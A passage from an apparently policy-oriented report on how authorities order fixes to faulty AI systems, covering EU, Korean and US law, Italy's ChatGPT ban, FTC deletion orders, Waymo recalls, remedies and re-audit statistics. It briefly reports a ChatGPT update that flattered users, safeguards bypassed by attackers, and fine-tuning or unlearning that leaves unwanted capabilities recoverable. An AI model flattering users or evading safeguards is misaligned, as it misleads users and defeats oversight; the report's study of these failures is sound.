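2. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, and the companies involved must cooperate.
3. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the relevant company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The deadline can be at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law says so.
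4. If the company doesn't do enough in time, the authority must ban or restrict the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
5. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The period is 30 days for practices that the Act bans outright.

If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the national measure was justified. This makes it harder for a government to ban a foreign product just to protect a local one.

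Fifteen working days is enough to rewrite the assistant's instructions, but probably not to retrain and retest a large model. A company that needs longer may have to restrict the system in the meantime. For example, the bank could stop using the assistant with self-employed applicants until the developer has fixed it.

A company can still face an order after a good audit. *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, also requires an authority to order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. For example, the bank's assistant might pass every required test but still refuse nearly everyone in one district because of a fault that the tests didn't cover.

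Companies also have duties that don't depend on an order. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A deployer that has reason to think the system endangers people must stop using it and tell the provider and the authority. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for general-purpose models.

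Most of this is still theoretical for loans. Article 79 has applied since August 2026, but the requirements for credit systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so until then an authority has few rules to enforce against the assistant. Many countries are also behind schedule. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

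### The developer, the bank or both

An order should go to whoever can remove the fault, and sometimes also to whoever can protect people until it is fixed. Article 79 allows this because its "operators" include deployers as well as providers.

Suppose the bank instructs the assistant in writing to expect a higher income from self-employed people, contrary to the lending rules. The bank can correct the instructions in an afternoon, so the order should bind only the bank. Ordering the developer to retrain the model would be slow and expensive, and it might not help.

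If a new version of the model skips pages in scanned accounts, as happened with Marta's invoices, only the developer can repair it, but the bank can have loan officers check the income figures immediately. The authority should order both, with a short deadline for the checks and a longer one for the repair. It should also require the bank to reopen refusals that the fault may have caused, because repairing the model doesn't change past decisions.

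The law makes the second order harder than it should be. If the developer sold the bank a finished loan-screening product, it is the product's provider and Article 79 covers it. If it supplied only a general-purpose model, the Commission supervises it, but skipping pages is unlikely to be a systemic risk across the EU. The Commission could still act if the developer had hidden the weakness in its documentation, and EUbusiness describes a special channel for companies that build on a model to report its developer. Otherwise, the bank may have to rely on its contract or find another model.

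### South Korea and Illinois

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, counts loan screening among its "high-impact" uses. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it. The Act encourages outside certification but doesn't require an audit. Its duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it, so they might not cover a bank that only used a finished product.

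A company that ignores a Korean order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount is trivial for a large developer, but the order could still matter if customers or investors took it seriously.

Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, by contrast, sets larger penalties but does not give anyone the power to order a change. The attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework or for making misleading statements about it. An unfavorable audit would be useful evidence for either claim. The maximum penalties are the same as for skipping the audit, up to $3 million for each repeated violation.

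The attorney general may have trouble using the audit, because the state receives only a redacted copy. The redacted passages might be the ones that show how serious the deviation was. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

The Illinois Act leaves other laws in place, so the attorney general could try the state's consumer fraud law, which lets a court order a company to stop a deceptive practice. That might work against a developer that advertised safeguards it didn't have, but not against one that described its weak safeguards honestly. Developers may also be able to follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says that standard would have to include comparable audits, and that the audit requirement may make the Act more likely to face a federal challenge.

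### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued one of the first orders against a widely used chatbot. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante imposed an emergency ban on processing Italians' data. On 11 April it suspended the ban and listed the changes it wanted, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

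In response to the order, OpenAI changed the product within weeks and restored the service. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach* reported that the changes addressed, among other things, users' right to refuse the use of their data for training.

The punishment took much longer, and a court later overturned it. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy during the period. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026.

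The court annulled the order on jurisdictional grounds and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland then, even though the case concerned earlier events.

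ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whom PPC Land cites, are less sure. The court did not say that Ireland could judge what OpenAI did before February 2024, so perhaps no authority can. They also warn that other foreign companies could launch in Europe first and then open an office in a country they prefer, which would move every unfinished case there. The ruling comes from a single judge, and the Garante may still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

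National authorities can still impose emergency bans after the ruling, because the GDPR lets them take urgent provisional measures. Italy's experience suggests that such measures are more dependable than fines. According to PPC Land, courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than Italy and made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition. The settlement required it to delete face data taken without consent and algorithms built with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models built on data that its app for children had collected without parents' permission.

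Deletion deprives a company of what it gained by breaking the rules, whereas a fine might be worth paying. Deletion makes more sense for a small model built mostly on unlawful data than for a general-purpose model where such data are a tiny part of the training data. Deleting a general-purpose model would also hurt thousands of customers who did nothing wrong. Since these companies settled, no court had to decide whether the FTC could have forced them to delete their models.

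The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023, is closer to the bank's situation because Rite Aid used technology from outside suppliers. From 2012 to 2020, cameras in hundreds of its shops compared customers' faces with those of suspected shoplifters. The FTC found that the system produced thousands of false matches, more often in mostly Black and Asian areas, and that staff followed, searched or accused innocent people. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or regularly checked it afterwards.

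Rite Aid agreed to an order that barred it from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images, along with any algorithms made from them. If it later used another such system, it had to test the system beforehand and at least once a year, and shut it down if it could not control the risks. The order made regular testing a legal duty for one company. But it came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, too late to protect the customers whom staff had wrongly accused.

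The FTC's priorities changed in 2025. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of earlier FTC orders that might burden AI innovation. In December the agency cancelled a 2024 order that had barred the maker of Rytr, a writing assistant, from selling a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC still acts against false advertising. Also that year, it ordered Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, to stop making accuracy claims without evidence. The company had advertised 98% accuracy, but independent testing had found 53% on general text.

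The Supreme Court has since given the president more control over such agencies. In June 2026, in a case about a fired FTC commissioner, it overruled a precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). An order against an AI company may therefore last only as long as the president supports it.

### Waymo and Anthropic's withdrawn models

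Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a chance to solve its problem before California stepped in. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones. In June it filed a voluntary software recall covering nearly 4,000 cars, after 13 incidents in two months (Curry, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, 2026). It began returning to freeways on 29 July, first in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

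On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions at the construction site.

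The California DMV changed Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing to bar its cars from freeways, but not from city streets (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The restriction will stay until Waymo proves it has fixed the safety problems (Focal News, *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards*, 2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where the order did not apply (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

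Even a narrow restriction can reduce safety. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If passengers switch to ordinary taxis, some may be hurt who would otherwise have been safe. However, that figure covers all roads, so it is weak evidence about freeway construction zones, where workers are on foot beside fast traffic.

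The US government acted more abruptly against Anthropic. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. A June executive order had said that it created no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

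None of the main cases began with an independent audit. A data leak prompted Italy's ban, and incidents on the road led to the Waymo case. Reuters had reported on Rite Aid's cameras in 2020, and there is no public record of an independent audit behind the action against Anthropic. The Workado case comes closest, because outside testing had contradicted the company's advertising. These well-known cases are not a representative sample, but they suggest that authorities have mostly acted on problems that were already visible. An audit would be most valuable for faults like the bank's, which bystanders cannot see.

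### How sure must an authority be?

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite another part, which would have overridden some state laws, because the wording was not precise enough.

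The bill raises separate questions about how serious a danger must be to justify ordering a change, how strong the evidence must be, and whether a judge must approve the order first. People often argue about these as if they were one question. A law could require a judge's approval but allow orders over moderate dangers, or let an agency act alone but only in an emergency.

The bank shows how the strength of the evidence can change from month to month. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a recent update raised its error rate from 8% to 12%, and otherwise the rate is still 8%. The monthly test of 500 decisions detects such a rise 92% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After one alarm, the chance that the rate has really risen is

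0.1 × 0.92 / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%

That would be enough for a court that asks whether something is more likely than not, as American courts usually do in civil cases, but not if the law required near certainty. A second alarm the next month would raise the chance to 97%, but if the rate has risen, waiting for that alarm would mean about 400 more wrong decisions. If the starting estimate of the chance of a rise had been 1%, one alarm would bring it only to 16%.

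How sure the authority needs to be that a system is faulty depends on what it plans to do. Suppose an order costs C whether or not the system is faulty, and prevents harm worth H if it is. The order is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above C / H. If the 400 extra errors cost applicants €500 each, H is €200,000 for each month of errors the order prevents.

| Order | Cost per month | Chance of a fault needed | After one alarm (67%) | After two alarms (97%) |
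|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers check every refusal | €40,000 | 20% | justified | justified |
| Suspend the assistant | €150,000 | 75% | not yet | justified |

The calculation is crude because it assumes each order prevents all the extra harm, and because money cannot fully measure what a wrong refusal does to someone. But it shows why one standard of proof for every order would be a mistake. An authority should be able to require extra checks on moderate evidence, but should need much stronger evidence to shut a system down.

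The same reasoning counts against the threshold in Anthropic's bill. If withdrawing a model for a month would cost $50 million and might prevent a disaster costing $1 billion, a 5% chance of the disaster would be enough to justify the withdrawal. But a court that had to find an imminent catastrophe might well refuse to order it. The word "imminent" also excludes dangers that build slowly, such as a model that helps someone prepare a weapon over many months.

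If officials can act on small probabilities, they can justify almost any order by imagining a large enough disaster. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected loss of $1 billion, and it is hard to prove that the chance is really one in a million. An authority that wants to act on a small probability should therefore have to show how it estimated that probability, and independent auditors should be able to examine the evidence.

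### Acting first or going to court first

The best argument for requiring a judge's approval is that officials could misuse the power to order changes for political ends. An official could threaten to have a model withdrawn because its developer had criticised the government, or drop an order because the developer had donated to a campaign. The president's new power to dismiss the heads of agencies makes both easier. Officials also make honest mistakes, and losing its main product for a few weeks could ruin a small company even if it later won in court.

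The main argument against going to court first is delay. If the bank's error rate had risen to 12%, a six-month court case would mean about 2,400 extra wrong decisions. With a model that can carry out cyberattacks, even a week might be too long. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, so going to court first need not take months, but they would need evidence they could understand quickly. A clear audit report could provide it.

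Under EU law, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure under Article 79. If the danger is too urgent to wait, the authority can act immediately, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. In all cases, the authority must give its exact reasons and explain how to appeal. A recital republished on the site Springlex extends these rights to developers of general-purpose models where needed.

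A developer can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision, so a developer that wants to keep its model on sale during the appeal has to ask the court for a temporary order. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that agencies cannot impose certain civil penalties through their own judges. Caputo explains that such cases now go to ordinary courts with juries. The ruling concerned penalties rather than safety restrictions, so it does not by itself prevent an agency from suspending a dangerous system.

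Affected people have weaker rights than companies. Marta can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take her complaint into account, but the AI Act doesn't entitle her to an order or even a detailed reply. If the bank successfully appeals against a restriction, nobody has to consult her before it is lifted. An authority could reduce this imbalance by publishing its reasons when it decides not to act on an audit that found a serious fault.

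A reasonable compromise would let an authority restrict or suspend a system at once for a short period, perhaps 30 days, on evidence that it publishes as far as security allows. To extend the order, it would have to persuade a court. Anthropic's nineteen days without a model would have fit within that limit, but the company would have known the grounds and could have contested them. Deletion should wait until appeals are over, because a developer can restart a suspended model in minutes but may need months and a great deal of money to rebuild a deleted one.

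## Making the change and proving that it worked

When an authority orders the fictional bank to repair its loan assistant, the bank and the developer first have to choose a remedy. The auditors then have to find out whether it worked, which can take longer than the repair.

The table lists the main remedies, from least to most drastic. The times are rough estimates for a system like the loan assistant.

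| Remedy | What it alters | Time | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the use | which cases the system handles | hours | bank |
| Add human review | who makes the final decision | days to weeks | bank |
| Change a threshold or instruction | the pass mark or the written instructions | hours, plus testing | bank |
| Add a filter | what enters or leaves the model | days to weeks | bank or developer |
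| Return to an earlier version | the whole model | about a day | developer, or the bank if the old version is still available |
| Fine-tune | the model's weights, through extra training on a small set of examples | days to weeks | developer, or the bank if the developer allows it |
| Remove learned material | the weights that hold particular knowledge | weeks | developer |
| Retrain | the whole model, from the beginning | months | developer |
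| Delete | the model and every copy | days to months | everyone who holds a copy |

### Limits and human review

An operator can restrict a system's use before anyone knows how to repair the fault. Waymo had no remedy ready when it issued its construction-zone recall in June 2026, so it restricted freeway driving while it developed one, according to a letter from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

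Limits fail when a company sets them in the wrong place or lifts them too soon. Waymo began returning to freeways in late July. On 30 November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The bank would set a limit in the wrong place if it took only self-employed applicants off the assistant when the fault was in how the assistant reads scanned accounts. Employees who upload scans would still get wrong decisions.

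Human review depends on the reviewer being right. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026, a preliminary report by federal accident investigators). Reviewers may also trust a system despite contrary evidence. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists this tendency, called automation bias, among the concerns of the report it covers.

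Reviewers at the bank would need to be quite good to bring the error rate down from 12% to 8%. If 1,200 of 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong, they have to correct 400. But if they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 8,800 correct decisions, they add 176 errors, so they have to correct 576 of the original 1,200, or nearly half.

### Thresholds, instructions and filters

Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases another. If the bank lowered the assistant's pass mark from 45 to 40, it would wrongly refuse fewer people but lend to more who cannot repay. The lower mark would not have helped Marta, the electrician whose invoices the assistant overlooked, because that mistake left her with a score of 30.

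The bank can also rewrite the assistant's instructions in minutes, but models do not always respond as intended. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested this in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), using four small models whose weights anyone can download. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that American lenders had refused and showed each model two versions of each application. The applicant's finances were the same in both, but one version placed the home in an area with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population and the other in a mostly white area with a similar relative income.

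With no instruction about fairness, Llama-3.1-8B refused the first version an average of 12 percentage points more often. Telling it to ignore the area's population cut the gap to 5.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same instruction raised the gap from 4.1 to 4.6 points, and a general reminder to obey fair-lending law raised it to 6.8.

The models' stated reasons also became vaguer. Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons in 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group. The models cited "Other" significantly more often for minority areas in 20 combinations before the reminder and in 35 after it. An applicant has no way to dispute "Other" because, unlike income or debt, it gives them no figure to check. The results may not hold for larger models, and the researchers used a non-standard prompt format that could have changed how strongly the models followed the instructions. Still, the bank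 would do better to remove population figures from the file than to ask the assistant to ignore them.

Some fairness instructions increase bias, and others appear to work only because they make the system useless. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) reports that two fairness instructions increased racial bias in simulated university admissions by 45% and 70%. In simulated hiring, several others led the model to reject every candidate, so it would have passed a test that measured only the gap between groups.

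The bank could add a filter that counts the pages in each upload and sends the file to a loan officer if the assistant has read fewer pages than that. This works well for a fault that is easy to describe, but filters are less dependable against people trying to get past them. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have only about a 7% chance of success, so a safeguard can stop about 93% of attempts and still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

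Auditors should check a company's claim that it has blocked something. In June 2026, sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on xAI's Grok platform, months after the company promised to deal with them (IBTimes UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026).

### Going back to an earlier version

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive behaviour. Two days after completing the release, the company changed the model's written instructions overnight to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. The company's tests gave good results because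 none measured flattery, although some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off.

The advantage of returning to the version that the bank's auditors examined is that they have already estimated its error rate, at 8%. That figure may no longer be right if the applicants have changed, and the old version brings back its faults, including any security holes that the developer has since closed. Returning to it is also possible only if the developer has kept it running.

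### Fine-tuning and its side effects

If the assistant misreads scanned tables, the developer can train it further on several thousand scans with the correct figures. The extra training may also unintentionally change other behaviour. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes the same problem in two models trained on ordinary data such as maths problems and computer code, and adapts training methods meant to preserve what a model has already learned.

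Developers may be able to find some of these side effects by comparing a model's internal workings before and after training, an approach developed in *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that safety tests can also give inconsistent results after fine-tuning. Auditors should therefore run them several times.

Repairs for bias can have side effects too. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 experiments, testing four techniques on ten small models. Each experiment targeted one of four kinds of bias: racial, religious, gender or professional. They scored the models on both stereotyping and coherence, so a model could not do well by producing nonsense. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. When they checked the other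 kinds of bias, the scores had got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) recommends changing a model's internal representations instead of relying on instructions alone. Chand and colleagues tried four techniques, and the results varied widely among the three that operate inside the model. One that edits the weights reduced the targeted stereotypes in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for instructions, but another did so in only 35%. The bank needs access to the weights to use any of the three. The benchmark they used consists of short passages about stereotypes, so it gives little idea of how large the side effects would be for loans.

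### Removing what a model has learned

"Unlearning" is further training meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as personal data or instructions for making weapons. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested six common methods by briefly retraining the models afterwards. In one case, the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to forget fell from 79% to between 66% and 71% after unlearning, then returned to about 77% after the retraining. The methods had mostly suppressed the knowledge without erasing it. Heavier unlearning sometimes caused permanent loss, but the loss usually extended to everything else the model knew. They found one case in which the loss looked both permanent and confined to the target material.

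Even routine compression can bring the knowledge back. Companies often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which this restored up to 83% of the removed knowledge, and points out that researchers usually test the uncompressed model. A newer removal method, described in *KUDA* (2026), still worked after compression, though the most compressed models became somewhat less useful. Auditors should therefore test the version that customers use.

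Keeping material out of a model from the start lasts longer than removing it later. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering the training data made models more than ten times as resistant to tampering as the best later fixes. *DETER* (2026) also suppressed what a model learned about the unwanted subject during its initial training, which more than doubled its resistance compared with filtering alone or with unlearning afterwards. Both approaches require training a new model, so they are better suited to a developer's next release than to an order with a 15-working-day deadline.

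An authority should also specify what it wants removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes deleting someone's data from a training set from preventing a model from producing text that resembles it. A company could do either and claim to have complied.

### Retraining and deletion

Retraining from scratch without the faulty data is the surest way to remove its influence, but it is too expensive for most faults, and the new model needs a complete audit because it may have new faults. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes a cheaper design for developers who plan ahead. They train several smaller models on separate parts of the data and average the results, so they can later drop any model trained on unlawful data.

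Deletion throws away all the computing that went into a model, which *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) calls "exceptionally harsh". According to the law firm Mintz, the photo app company Everalbum had 90 days to delete its algorithms under its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, and confirmed in January 2022 that it had done so. The commission's order against Rite Aid also covered third parties that had received the company's data (WilmerHale, *FTC Announces Groundbreaking Action Against Rite Aid for Unfair Use of AI*, 2024).

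It is very difficult to verify that a company has deleted a model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that anyone with access can copy a model's weights quickly, and that further training can make a copy hard to recognise. Authorities therefore rely on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. Auditors could check backups, access logs and computing records, but they cannot prove that nobody kept a copy elsewhere.

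### How many decisions prove a repair?

The original audit of 500 decisions could not rule out an error rate above 10%. After a breach, the authority can reasonably ask for stronger proof that the rate is below 10%. Two risks determine how many decisions the specialists must re-examine. If the true rate is still 10%, the chance that the system passes should be no more than 5%. If the repair has brought the rate down to 8%, the system should have a 90% chance of passing. The number needed is

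n = ((1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 1.282 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.10 − 0.08))² ≈ 1,770

The system passes if the specialists find no more than 155 errors, or 8.8%. At half an hour per file, they need 885 hours, which is a month's work for six people. At their usual pace of 500 files a month, the review would take three and a half months.

A more thorough repair is much easier to prove:

| True error rate after the repair | Decisions needed |
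|---|---|
| 9% | 7,400 |
| 8% | 1,770 |
| 7% | 750 |
| 6% | 400 |
| 5% | 240 |

This gives the bank a reason to aim well below the ceiling. But the calculation covers only the overall rate. To prove separately that self-employed applicants' rate is below 10%, the specialists would need another sample of 1,770 if that rate is also 8%. Only 2,000 self-employed people apply each month, so the specialists would have to re-examine almost all of a month's files.

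The authority should also limit the number of attempts. A system whose true error rate is still 10% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and so a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. But a single failure does not prove that the repair was useless, because a system with a true error rate of 8% fails about one time in ten.

### Failures too rare to count

For rare and serious failures, such as the assistant showing one applicant's bank statements to another, the auditors hope to find none. After n independent trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 5%. This rule of three is why 3,000 test applications without a failure could show only that the rate was below about 0.1%.

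To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If they designed the test to allow one failure, they would need about 474,000 trials. The bank handles 10,000 applications a month, so testing on 300,000 real applications would take two and a half years, and someone would have to notice every failure.

Testing with simulated applications is faster, but only if the applications are independent. If auditors make a thousand slightly different versions of each of 300 documents, and the failure depends mainly on the document, they have the equivalent of about 300 independent trials, not 300,000. That supports a limit on the failure rate no tighter than 1%.

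The rule gives little reassurance about deliberate misuse, because an attacker who finds one input that works will keep using it, however rare it is among ordinary applications. To test for deliberate misuse, auditors need skilled people who try to break the repair, and the auditors should report how much time and access those people had.

### From reproducing the fault to closing the order

In 2025 some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But Austin's school district counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the updates (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In December Waymo told the regulator that every affected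 vehicle had the new software (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

Nearly a year later, the regulator began investigating whether the repair was adequate, because most known incidents had happened after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Citations are an incomplete measure because someone has to record each violation and schools close for the summer. Waymo's December report was evidence that the company had installed the update, but it gave no evidence that the cars would stay stopped for school buses.

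The auditors who re-audit the loan assistant have to answer that harder question. They start by reproducing the fault, so the developer must keep the faulty version. They give it 200 scanned accounts and find that it skips a page in 60 of them. Without this step, a later clean result could just mean that the test cannot detect the fault.

They then try the repaired version on 200 comparable scans that the developer has never seen. If it reads every page, the rule of three puts the rate of skipped pages below 1.5%. Next, the repaired version can run in the background on live applications while specialists re-examine 1,770 of its recommendations.

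Next the auditors rerun the earlier tests to look for new faults. Running both versions on the same 500 files gives much stronger evidence than using a different sample for each. Suppose the faulty version gets 60 wrong and the repaired one 40. With separate samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the versions were equally good. With the same files, the auditors might find that the repair corrected 25 decisions and introduced 5 new errors. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 0.03% of the time if the versions were equally good. The auditors should read the five files with new errors, because they may have something in common.

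Background tests leave out the loan officers, so the auditors must also monitor the system in live use, with sequential tests that let them check the results at any time. For Waymo's construction-zone recall, NHTSA requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones, which takes about five years. The bank makes 120,000 decisions a year, so one year of monitoring may be enough.

The authority should write the conditions for closing the order before the repair begins, so that nobody can relax them to suit the results. In the bank's case, it could require the assistant to pass the test of 1,770 decisions with no group's rate clearly above 10%, and to complete three months of live use without a confirmed alarm. It could also require the bank to reopen the refusals that the fault may have caused.

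### Copies that nobody can recall

These steps work only if someone can replace the faulty model. If the developer has published the weights, it can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open models by the think tank CFG, warns that such models "cannot be contained" after release and that others can retrain them to remove safeguards.

An authority can still order the developer and the websites that host the model to stop distributing the faulty version and to warn the users they know about. It can also forbid banks and other regulated companies from using that version. These orders would not stop a criminal who has a copy. The International AI Safety Report found in 2025 that open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a dangerous ability that a developer removes from a closed model may soon be available in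 one that people can download. The most useful test for the most serious risks is therefore the one done before release.

### One model under many systems

A repair to a shared model reaches every system built on it. Suppose 200 companies use the model beneath the loan assistant, and an update that fixes page-reading has a 2% chance of causing a serious fault in each of their systems. On average, the update would break four systems, and if the faults were independent, the chance of breaking at least one would be 98%.

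The developer should therefore test the update on several typical uses and release it to a few customers first. It should also keep the old version available long enough for the other customers to run their own tests, unless the old version is too dangerous. One re-audit can check whether the model now reads every page, and all 200 companies can rely on that finding. Each company still has to check its own product, because its instructions and data differ from the others'.

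### A repair that harms someone else

An overall error rate can hide the cost of a repair. Suppose the faulty version gets 28% of decisions wrong for self-employed applicants, who are a fifth of the total, and 8% wrong for everyone else, which makes 12% overall. The developer has two possible repairs:

| | Self-employed | Everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty version | 28% | 8% | 12% |
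| Repair A | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Repair B | 4% | 9% | 8% |

Both repairs meet the bank's criterion. Repair B prevents 480 wrong decisions a month among the self-employed but causes 80 new ones among the other 8,000 applicants. Repair A prevents 400 without increasing wrong decisions in either group, so the authority should prefer it. If only Repair B were available, it would still be much better than leaving the fault in place, but the bank should tell its loan officers about the new errors and keep looking for a better repair.

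The auditors should also check for unfairness within groups. Chand and colleagues cite research showing that a system can be fair to each of several groups and still be unfair to people who belong to more than one, such as self-employed women. Testing these smaller groups requires larger samples, so the auditors have to decide in advance which combinations matter most.

### When people depend on the service

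Switching off a faulty system can also cause harm. If a loan officer needs half an hour to decide an application without the assistant, 10,000 applications a month would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 33 full-time staff. A bank without those people would leave applicants waiting for weeks. If the bank stopped using the assistant only for the 2,000 self-employed applicants, it would need only about seven staff to decide those applications.

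Deployers should therefore prepare a fallback in advance and test it during ordinary audits. The bank could process one day's applications by hand each quarter and record how long it takes and how many decisions are wrong. If the officers made more mistakes than the faulty assistant, suspending it would make matters worse, and the authority should instead order extra checks while the developer works on the repair.

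## What audit regimes in force have achieved

When judging an audit regime, it helps to ask separately whether audits took place, whether they found faults, and whether anyone changed the system afterwards. A law can get hundreds of companies audited without the auditors finding anything, and a company can fail to fix a serious fault that auditors do find. It is hardest to establish that an audit led to a change, because the company may have fixed the fault for other reasons.

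### Face analysis in 2018

One of the clearest examples of systems improving after an audit involved no audit law. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and they named the suppliers as Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. All three products were least accurate for darker-skinned women.

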